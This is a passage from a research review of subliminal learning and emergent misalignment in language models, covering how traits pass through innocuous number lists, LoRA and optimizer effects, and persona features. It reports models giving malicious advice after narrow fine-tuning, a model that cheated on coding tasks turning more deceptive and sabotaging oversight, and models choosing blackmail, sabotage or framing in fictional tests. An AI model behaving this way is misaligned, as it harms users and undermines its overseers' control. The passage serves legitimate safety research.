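The Pythia teachers probably account for some of the difference. Their fine-tuning had also taught them to stop early, so they wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per completion on average, and there was almost no order to remove. The artificial lists usually contained ten numbers, which gave students many more draws from the revealing distribution. When Tang and colleagues shortened the lists to one number each, the share of dog transfer that survived in Pythia-160M fell from 62% to 29%. Teachers that wrote longer completions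 also lost more of their effect when independent draws replaced their numbers.

Frequencies alone can therefore carry a preference, but the Pythia percentages are a poor estimate of how much frequencies matter in lists written by chat models.

### Animal names in soft labels

Transfer from soft labels fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. The training text was ordinary prose screened for mentions of animals, but words related to the teacher's animal still entered the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they entered the untuned model's. Some transfer remained between copies of Pythia-160M, but it did not necessarily come from meaningless connections, because related words such as "cub" may have stayed in the loss.

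Teachers with similarly strong preferences can pass on different amounts of them through these probabilities. When Tang and colleagues moved statements about bears from the end to the beginning of the teacher's training documents, the teacher favoured bears about as strongly as before, but its students acquired much less of the preference.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed the theory behind the data-selection method that Syla and Li describe in their lecture notes. It ignores the inside of the model and deals only with the probabilities of whole responses. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$, it assumes that

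$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s]\approx\phi(s)\cdot\psi(p,r)$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the prompt and response. Each has about 10,000 coordinates. The formula assumes that these are enough to reproduce the log-probabilities for every possible system prompt and response. This is a strong assumption, because a full table of those values would be astronomically large. Measurements on several language models support the formula as an approximation. The structure is absent in untrained models and emerges during pretraining.

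If $\phi(\varnothing)$ represents no system prompt, the effect of the trait prompt $s$ is the vector $v_s=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$. A response is positively correlated with the trait if $v_s\cdot\psi(p,r)>0$, meaning the trait prompt makes that response more likely. Each number list has at most a faint correlation with a love of owls, but the correlations can add up over thousands of lists.

The theory also assumes that fine-tuning changes only the model's default vector $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves $\psi$ almost fixed. Training on the teacher's lists then moves the default vector along their average $\psi$. Let $T$ be the prompted teacher's distribution over lists and $C$ the unprompted control's. Relative to a control student, the movement along the trait vector is proportional to

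$$v_s\cdot\left(\operatorname{average}_{T}\psi-\operatorname{average}_{C}\psi\right)\approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|C)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\|T)\ge 0$$

The equation holds because $v_s\cdot\psi$ is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the control's. For small changes, the sum of the two KL divergences equals $D^{\top}FD$, the quantity in the one-step theorem. Under log-linearity, a version of the same guarantee therefore holds for prompted teachers, even if the prompt does not act like a vector inside the network. This version has the same gap, because moving along $v_s$ does not ensure that the answer "owl" becomes more likely.

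The prediction about different model families comes from a further assumption, that $\psi$ is roughly the same in all language models. If so, a list faintly correlated with owls in one model is also faintly correlated with owls in another, and training on it should change both models in the same direction. Results from the selection method support this. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that preference data selected with one model produced the intended trait in models with other architectures. Hu and colleagues likewise selected ordinary chatbot data that made different student models sycophantic or misaligned. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can carry favourable views of New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families.

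Results from number lists fit the prediction badly. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of several sizes on lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The 7B student named cats 65.7 percentage points more often after training, while the changes in the other four sizes ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo failed in both directions for cats, dogs and tigers. Tang and colleagues did find cross-model transfer in smaller models, so separate models can share some correlations between numbers and animals, but most of these correlations seem to be specific to one model.

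### Which accounts compete?

The steering-vector and divergence-token accounts describe the same process, the first inside the model and the second in its text. A vector may change many probabilities slightly, but it changes the most likely token only where two candidates were already almost tied. A change throughout the model can therefore appear at a small fraction of positions in the text. Log-linearity describes the same shift at the level of whole responses, and number frequencies are the part of that shift that remains when one ignores context. The cross-kernel describes the reverse step, in which correcting the student's digits changes its answer about animals.

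Token entanglement competes with these accounts if it places the link between numbers and animals in the output layer. A broader version, in which certain numbers push a model toward certain animals by any route, is compatible with them. The Pythia experiment with reassigned frequencies supports this broader version. The shuffling results show that in larger chat models, a number's effect usually also depends on its context.

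Researchers also disagree over whether a prompted teacher's student learns something close to one constant vector or a finer pattern of changes across layers. Blank and colleagues' interventions in Qwen support the vector, while Hadley and Gultepe's training experiment in Gemma and Llama supports the finer pattern. Both teams could be right about the models they tested.

Log-linearity and Hadley and Gultepe's random-network account differ most on what separate models have in common. Changing the student should matter little if the connections between text and traits are universal, but should destroy the effect if they are accidents of one model's weights. The answer probably depends on the carrier text. Models trained on similar writing are likely to learn similar associations between words, but much less likely to associate the same three-digit number with owls.

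## Does transfer depend on low-rank adapters or the optimizer?

Cloud and colleagues proved their one-step theorem for plain gradient descent on all of a student's weights. Blank and colleagues reran the digit classifier experiment and confirmed that these conditions are enough for transfer there. In their language model experiments, however, students built on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B acquired a preference only when trained through a LoRA adapter with an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the step separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues even called subliminal learning "a LoRA artifact".

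### The rise and fall with rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists for three epochs with AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer. They varied the adapter's rank $r$, kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and set $\alpha=r$. The table shows the share of answers that contained the teacher's animal. The system prompt identified the student as either Qwen (the default) or Claude, and was the same in training and testing.

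| Rank | Wolf, "Qwen" prompt | Wolf, "Claude" prompt | Cat, "Qwen" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 65.6% | 39.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 74.4% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 56.5% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 10.3% | 14.4% | 1.8% |

The untrained model's rates were 8.9% for wolves and 9.5% for cats. Under the default prompt, transfer rose with rank and then fell, and the best rank differed between animals. Training all the weights produced no transfer. But with the "Claude" prompt, even a rank-1 adapter passed on much of the preference for wolves, so a low rank does not by itself prevent transfer.

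The match between training and test prompts mattered at least as much as rank. Rank-32 students trained with the "Qwen" prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under that prompt, 12.9% with an empty prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Students trained with an empty prompt scored 18.8% under the ChatGPT prompt, so hardly any of the preference that the Qwen-trained students acquired seems to have carried over to it. Matching the prompts was not always enough, since cat students trained and tested with the "Claude" prompt never exceeded 2.6%.

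Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the preference largely disappeared when the adapter was active everywhere else. This is less surprising given the cross-kernel, because two inputs that begin with the same words use many of the same weights in the same way. A test with a different system prompt can therefore miss a preference that the student has.

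### Learning rate and unique data

Lawrence Feng's forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) attributes the weak results at low rank to the shared learning rate. A short calculation shows why the rate matters. For one training example $x$, let $a=Ax$ be the $r$ numbers that the adapter's first matrix passes to its second. Adam's first step changes every entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each output of the layer then changes by about

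$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta\sum_{j=1}^{r}|a_j|$$

With $\alpha=r$, the fraction equals 1 and the sum grows with $r$, so a rank-32 adapter initially changes the layer's outputs about 32 times as much as a rank-1 adapter does. If $\alpha$ stays fixed instead, the fraction shrinks as $r$ grows, which cancels the growth of the sum. Nief and colleagues therefore varied the effective size of the training steps along with the rank.

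Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and excluded students that no longer wrote coherent prose. Transfer then no longer rose with rank at first. It was strongest at the lowest ranks and still fell at high ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student mentioned cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

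More data removed most of that difference. With 500,000 unique lists, students at every tested rank and fully fine-tuned students all acquired the preference strongly. Repetition was a poor substitute for more unique lists. High-rank students acquired less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate to maximize how strongly the student showed the trait. This is a reasonable way to test whether transfer can occur at a given rank, but it gives less evidence about how often transfer would occur with an ordinary learning rate.

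Some earlier failures may also have been transfer too weak for the test to detect. Feng followed a fully fine-tuned student through training on 500,000 lists. For about the first thousand steps, it almost never named the cat, although the probability it gave to "cat" was already rising smoothly. The sampling method excluded unlikely tokens, so the answers did not reflect this rise until the probability passed a threshold. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measured probabilities directly in students of Qwen3-VL, a model that also processes images, after training on 100,000 lists. The log-probability of the teacher's answer rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 48 and 31.

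Full fine-tuning can transfer a trait with little data if the teacher's signal is strong. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) steered the teacher as strongly as they could while it still wrote valid number lists. Fully fine-tuned students of these teachers acquired the trait in four models. The students usually trained on only 10,000 lists, the number at which students of prompted teachers had failed to acquire the trait.

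The effect of rank also depends on the kind of training. Feng's post reported that transfer increased with rank in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Later experiments by Feng and colleagues on more datasets did not support the idea that DPO generally reverses the effect of rank. Where the trait transferred, models trained with low-rank adapters acquired it more strongly than fully fine-tuned models, and transfer stayed flat as rank increased for some datasets and fell for others. In the digit classifier, transfer rose with rank, peaked between ranks 8 and 64, and then fell. A very low rank may be too restrictive for learning to recognize digits, even if it is enough for learning to prefer a particular animal.

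### Why plain gradient descent might fail

Blank and colleagues traced the failure of plain gradient descent to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose gradients were far larger than those of the rest. These weights dominated each step and overwhelmed the weak, consistent push toward the teacher's steering vector. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, so no small group of weights can dominate.

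To test this, they trained one student with Adam for an epoch and recorded the scaling Adam gave each weight. They then trained a new student by gradient descent with those scalings frozen, and the preference transferred. It also transferred when they kept only the smallest tenth of the scalings, which belong to the weights with the largest gradients, and gave all other weights a common value. It transferred even when they froze the large-gradient weights at zero. Transfer evidently did not depend on those weights, as long as they did not dominate training.

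Plain gradient descent still failed to produce transfer after Blank and colleagues adjusted its learning rate to reach about the same training loss as Adam. But Nief and colleagues, despite their conclusion about LoRA, found that plain gradient descent transferred preferences about as well as AdamW. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce that result in the same setting and could not.

Feng and colleagues found that transfer can depend on the amount of unique data. When they trained rank-8 students with plain gradient descent for 4,500 steps, the preference transferred from 100,000 unique lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated for 30 epochs. With AdamW, it transferred even from the repeated lists.

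Tang and colleagues came closest to a fully matched experiment. They made one dog-loving and one lion-loving teacher from Pythia-160M and trained every student on the same 10,000 lists from its teacher for 20 epochs. They tested LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with AdamW and with plain gradient descent, tried a range of learning rates for each combination, and trained a matching control for every student. With LoRA, plain gradient descent produced at least as much transfer as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher. With full fine-tuning, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, while plain gradient descent produced some, though less than with LoRA.

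At one learning rate, AdamW damaged the fully fine-tuned models' ability to predict ordinary text at least as much as plain gradient descent had, and still transferred nothing, so the lack of transfer was not simply due to AdamW changing the models too little. The damage is also the main weakness of the positive result. In students that acquired the preference, the average loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, so the probability they gave the correct next token fell to between about a third and a fiftieth of its former value. One of the five fully fine-tuned dog students at the chosen learning rate predicted text no better than a model based only on how common each token is.

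The table shows which combinations produced transfer in language models:

| Study | Teacher and number of lists | LoRA, adaptive | LoRA, plain | All weights, adaptive | All weights, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted, 10,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted, 10,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered, 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
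| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 10,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted, up to 1 million | Yes | Yes, with 100,000 | Yes, with 500,000 | Not reported |

### What LoRA does to the guarantee

In full fine-tuning, a plain gradient step changes a weight matrix by $-\eta\nabla_W L$. In LoRA, only $B$ moves in the first step, because it starts at zero, and the full matrix changes by

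$$\Delta W=-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\nabla_W L\;A^{\top}A$$

The factor $A^{\top}A$ removes every part of the gradient outside the span of $A$'s $r$ rows. It changes the cross-kernel in the same way, because a carrier output can affect a trait output only through those input directions. For a single random draw of $A$, the student's step can point away from the teacher displacement $D$. But if the entries of $A$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected value of $A^{\top}A$ is a multiple of the identity. The average step is then parallel to $FD$, the full fine-tuning step, so the guarantee holds on average.

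So the one-step theory gives no reason to expect transfer to require LoRA. Low ranks more likely help later in training, when a student with fewer adjustable directions has fewer ways to fit the random errors in its hard labels. That would also explain why full fine-tuning needs more unique lists or a stronger teacher signal.

### How an adaptive optimizer can reverse the first step

An adaptive optimizer multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix $P$ with positive entries, so the student's first step becomes $\eta PFD$. Its inner product with the teacher displacement is $\eta D^{\top}PFD$, which can be negative even though neither $P$ nor $F$ can reverse a direction by itself.

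Suppose that both models start at (0, 0), training takes the teacher to $D=(1,2)$, and the carrier task has the Fisher matrix

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}10&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad FD=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inner product of $FD$ with $D$ is $4-2=2$, so a small plain gradient step takes the student closer to the teacher. Adam's first step moves each weight by the same amount, which corresponds to $P=\operatorname{diag}(1/4,\,1)$ and gives

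$$PFD=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D^{\top}PFD=1-2=-1$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the student moves to (0.01, −0.01), and its distance from the teacher grows from 2.236 to 2.241. Its imitation still improves, with the quadratic approximation to the carrier loss falling from 1 to 0.95. If the teacher reached $D$ by a single plain gradient step, the student has also become slightly worse at the teacher's objective, which the theorem rules out for plain gradient descent.

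The guarantee holds again if the same fixed $P$ also scaled the teacher's step. The teacher's gradient is then proportional to $-P^{-1}D$, so the two scalings cancel and the change in the teacher's loss is again proportional to $-D^{\top}FD$. Using a fixed $P$ is equivalent to measuring each weight in its own units. But Adam's scaling depends on the gradients, so a teacher and student that train on different tasks will normally have different scalings. A prompted teacher takes no optimizer step, so it has no scaling to match the student's.

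In this example, the reversal is temporary. With a fixed $P$, small steps and a linear network, the student would eventually reach the teacher, because $F$ has no invisible directions. Adaptive scaling can also speed up transfer by taking relatively larger steps in flat directions. Plain gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction. If the step size is ideal for that direction and a trait lies in one a thousand times flatter, the student recovers only 26% of the trait component after 300 steps.

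Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradient descent still needed more unique lists when Feng and colleagues held the number of steps fixed. Adam's scaling also has a drawback, because a weight whose gradient is mostly sampling noise moves about as far as one with a consistent signal. Full fine-tuning trains many more of these noisy weights than LoRA does, which may be why AdamW failed with full fine-tuning in Tang and colleagues' experiment while plain gradient descent succeeded.

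### The experiment still missing

Transfer in language models does not require LoRA or an adaptive optimizer. It occurred in Pythia-160M without either, but nobody has yet shown this in a larger language model. It is unclear why plain gradient descent with LoRA worked for Nief and colleagues but not for Blank and colleagues, when both used Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists. One possible reason is that Blank and colleagues' lists were less varied because, as Feng found, they had used the same random seed for every request to the teacher. The first number in each reply was about as unpredictable as a choice among 100 equally likely numbers, compared with almost 800 in freshly generated lists.

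A matched experiment could settle most of this by repeating Tang and colleagues' four combinations in Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 fresh lists. The experimenters should train every student for the same number of steps and choose learning rates by the loss on unseen number lists, so that the choice doesn't favour transfer. They should measure the probability of the animal's name as well as sampled answers, under both matching and different system prompts. They also need several independently generated datasets, because Nief and colleagues found that results varied more between datasets than between training runs on the same one.

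Training more students on soft labels for the same 10,000 lists, with animal names left out of the loss, would show whether sampling noise prevents transfer under full fine-tuning with AdamW.

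## Which other traits come along with the one being trained?

A model can pick up a preference from number lists that never mention it. Other training data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, show a behaviour openly, and a model trained on them learns that behaviour by ordinary imitation. Such narrow training may also change the model's behaviour almost everywhere, or hardly at all beyond the training examples.

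### Emergent misalignment

In the 2025 emergent misalignment study described earlier, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each kind of answer and tested it with 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal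 or unethical acts.

All the datasets of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the datasets of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. But a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

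The effect also occurs without imitation. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it became misaligned too. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had some representation of bad character that the rewards could strengthen.

The rates depend heavily on the data. In mixtures of 6,000 right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with coding data it appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. The resulting misalignment sometimes shows up in some tests but not others. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet it scored 0% on the 44 questions.

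### One internal direction or several

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each with its own direction. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning on wrong answers had increased their activation, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

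The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Testing only the model's answers can therefore miss an internal change that would show up in those answers with more of the same data.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%, and could lower it in misaligned models to nearly its original rate. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

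These interventions show that a single direction can control misalignment, but not that all harmful datasets act through the same one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's exact pattern of misbehaviour.

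Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets, including some they had rewritten as code without changing the content:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
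|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned. The shared direction seems to be specific to datasets with a similar format. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

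### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

In principle, a model could always learn only the narrow task, such as giving bad advice about cars, and behave well otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest that adopting a bad persona is an easier way to reduce the training loss. The persona makes the wrong answers about cars more likely, but the model also takes on the persona's other behaviour.

A small linear model shows when this happens. Let the tendency to misbehave on subject $i$ be

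$$f_i=c\,g+s_i$$

where $g$ is a weight shared by all subjects, $s_i$ is a weight for subject $i$ alone, and $c$ sets how strongly behaviour depends on the shared weight. All the weights start at zero. If training raises $f_1$ to 1, gradient descent changes $g$ and $s_1$ in the ratio $c$ to 1, and the tendency on every other subject rises to

$$\frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

The numerator is the cross-kernel between two subjects, and the denominator is the kernel of the trained subject with itself. The other subjects acquire 90% of the trained tendency when $c=3$ and 10% when $c=1/3$. For both values of $c$, the purely narrow solution, $s_1=1$ and $g=0$, fits the training data as well as the solution gradient descent finds, but when $c=3$ it requires a weight change more than three times as large.

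Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that language models, too, learn broad misalignment more easily than a narrow version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the training schedule on one harmful dataset. They found no strongly trained model that stayed better aligned elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' argument, but some other method might still find a narrow solution.

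The linear model also predicts that training good behaviour on one subject can undo much of the damage on others. With $c=3$, suppose we train on subject 1, then on subject 2 until $f_2$ returns to zero. The second round lowers $f_1$ from 1 to 0.19 and the tendency on all other subjects from 0.9 to 0.09. What remains on subject 1 comes mostly from $s_1$, which the second round doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in GPT-4o after training it on insecure code. Only 35 training steps on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, as we would expect from the leftover $s_1$.

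Such quick recoveries may partly reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

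### How far misalignment spreads

Askin and colleagues separated the subject of a request from its task by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but unevenly across tasks, and was usually strongest on the task used in training. Training on advice also strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both tasks involve telling the user what to do.

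Some requests also leave more room for harm than others. A model can easily recommend something harmful when asked about a risky investment, but it has little chance to when summarizing a mathematical passage. Prompts that a separate model judged to leave more room for harm produced more misaligned answers. A low rate of misaligned summaries therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the disposition.

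This pattern can occur without bad personas. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, where each task had two equally arbitrary answer rules. They called one rule aligned and the other misaligned, and taught the model to use the aligned rule. When they then trained it on the misaligned rule for one combination of subject and task, that rule spread more to similar tasks than to similar subjects. The sequences contained no bad personas for the model to learn, so shared computation alone can make the effects of narrow training spread. In a comparison of six tasks, the misaligned rule also spread further across subjects when the model had learned the task well, perhaps because it used the same computation for all subjects.

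Li, Dai and colleagues tried to use the original model to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations on harmful training data and on 822 ordinary chatbot prompts, then measured each prompt's distance from the average of the training data. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

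That correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. It was calculated from average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and it comes from the layer that worked best, although the pattern appeared across many layers. There was also a confound in three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), where closer prompts were more open-ended and so left more room for harmful answers.

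### The trait-transfer matrix

Traits can also spread to their neighbours when the training data have no content related to them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measures this with a matrix. Each row stands for a teacher's trait $z$, such as a love of emerald, and each column for a possible answer $z'$ from the student, such as "green":

$$SL(z,z')=\operatorname{average}_q\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

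The average is over ten questions $q$ about favourites. The first probability comes from the student after training and the second from the student before training. The diagonal entries, where $z'=z$, show ordinary subliminal learning, and the other entries show what else the student acquires.

The researchers used 30 cities, 30 animals or 30 colours at a time, with each set sorted into six groups, such as shades of red. They adjusted the matrix for its row and column averages to remove shifts common to all teachers or all answers. In all 30 combinations of model, carrier task and training method, transfer to other traits was stronger within groups than between them. The group pattern was also similar across five models trained on number lists, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours.

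Similar internal representations predict much of the matrix. One measure is how much each answer gains when the teacher vector is added to the untrained model. In 12 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, its correlation with the matrix ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. A simpler measure, based on whether two traits shift the teacher's carrier outputs in similar ways, had correlations from 0.28 to 0.72. Correlations for measures based on the entangled numbers never exceeded 0.44. For number carriers, the first two measures predicted transfer better when students learned from soft labels, perhaps because sampling noise obscured the pattern in hard-label training.

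Early in training, almost all teachers had the same effect. The untrained Qwen model strongly preferred blue, but after 43 steps, students of 29 of the 30 colour teachers were less likely to name it. The matrix compares students with the untrained model, so this shift may come largely from training on numbers, regardless of the teacher. Differences between teachers emerged later. The matrix's effective rank, which roughly counts its independent patterns, rose from 1.09 at step 43 to 4.74 at step 471. Over the same period, its correlation with the activation measure, excluding the diagonal, rose from 0.15 to 0.74.

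When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's log-probabilities for "red", "scarlet", "crimson" and "vermilion" all rose by similar amounts at first, relative to a control student. By the end, red had gained 10.89 nats and scarlet 6.21, but vermilion only 0.16. A gain of 10.89 nats multiplies a probability by more than 50,000, so red must have been very unlikely in the control. Rare answers have more room to gain, but even when the researchers compared final probabilities, related answers were often more likely than the one matching the teacher's trait.

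The matrix is different when a teacher has two favourite colours. If the prompts for the two colours changed the model's activations in similar directions, the student usually gained or lost both preferences together. In 22% of these pairs, one preference rose above the control and the other fell below it, compared with 58% of pairs whose prompts changed activations in opposing directions. One preference can evidently prevent another in the same teacher from transferring.

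### What emergent and subliminal misalignment share

Askin and colleagues also used their misaligned models as teachers. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model that learned from a teacher on harmless requests, after a filter had removed misaligned answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teachers' text, 71.5% for those trained on soft labels, and 67.2% for those trained by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores text that the student writes.

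Training on the teachers' text about mathematics problems produced a rate of only 25.6%. The requests in the first dataset covered the same four tasks as the harmful data, so the teachers' answers may have kept faint signs of their character even after filtering. Text about mathematics is less able to carry such signs. When students learned the teachers' soft labels on existing correct solutions, the rate was still 21.8%. The text was the same for every teacher, so any information about the teacher had to come from its probabilities. Repeating this experiment with an aligned teacher would show how much of the rise from 6.7% came from the teacher's misalignment and how much from further training.

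With soft labels, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-14B with two models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and one on sports summaries. The last three columns give the student's rate of misaligned answers:

| Teacher supplying probabilities | Model writing the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice |
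|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% |

Changing the writer made little difference, but changing the teacher altered the whole pattern. In the linear formula $\eta FD$, the teacher supplies the displacement $D$ and the text determines the Fisher matrix $F$. Mathematical text may reveal less of $D$, which would explain the weaker transfer. But $F$ can also change the direction in which the student moves, so the formula doesn't guarantee that students will keep the teacher's pattern this closely.

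Emergent and subliminal misalignment both spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. Each teacher acquired this pattern through emergent misalignment, and its student may have copied it, so the two patterns don't necessarily come from the same process.

In both settings, training on aligned data or with an aligned teacher restored good behaviour broadly. Aligned teachers returned misaligned students almost to their original rates, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes alignment easier to restore. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because they filtered the misaligned teachers' text but not the aligned teachers'.

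### When good behaviour stays narrow

Extending good behaviour to situations where a model never had it is different from restoring an earlier disposition. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, the model sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The team wrote about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model declined the unethical option, then trained it on them. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

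The rate fell to 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of this kind. But training on these close copies of the test did not reduce misalignment in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had similar training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the training scenarios.

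Conversations that looked less like the test, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model only gave them advice, worked better as training data. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%.

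Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on documents about AI behaviour, before any fine-tuning on conversations, has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

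OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports shorter-lived effects. Documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned on tests similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests of conversations and agents, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. Bad traits can evidently stay narrow too, so whether a trait is good or bad doesn't fully explain the contrast with emergent misalignment.

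### Does the cross-kernel explain the difference?

Under the first-order rule, a training step on one behaviour also changes another when the cross-kernel between them is large, and barely changes it when the cross-kernel is near zero. Inferring the cross-kernel from the outcome only redescribes what happened. The rule explains the spread if measurements made before training predict which trained behaviours will affect others.

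One part of the cross-kernel is relatively easy to measure. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix of weights, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of a model output with respect to the result. For two outputs on different prompts, the layer contributes

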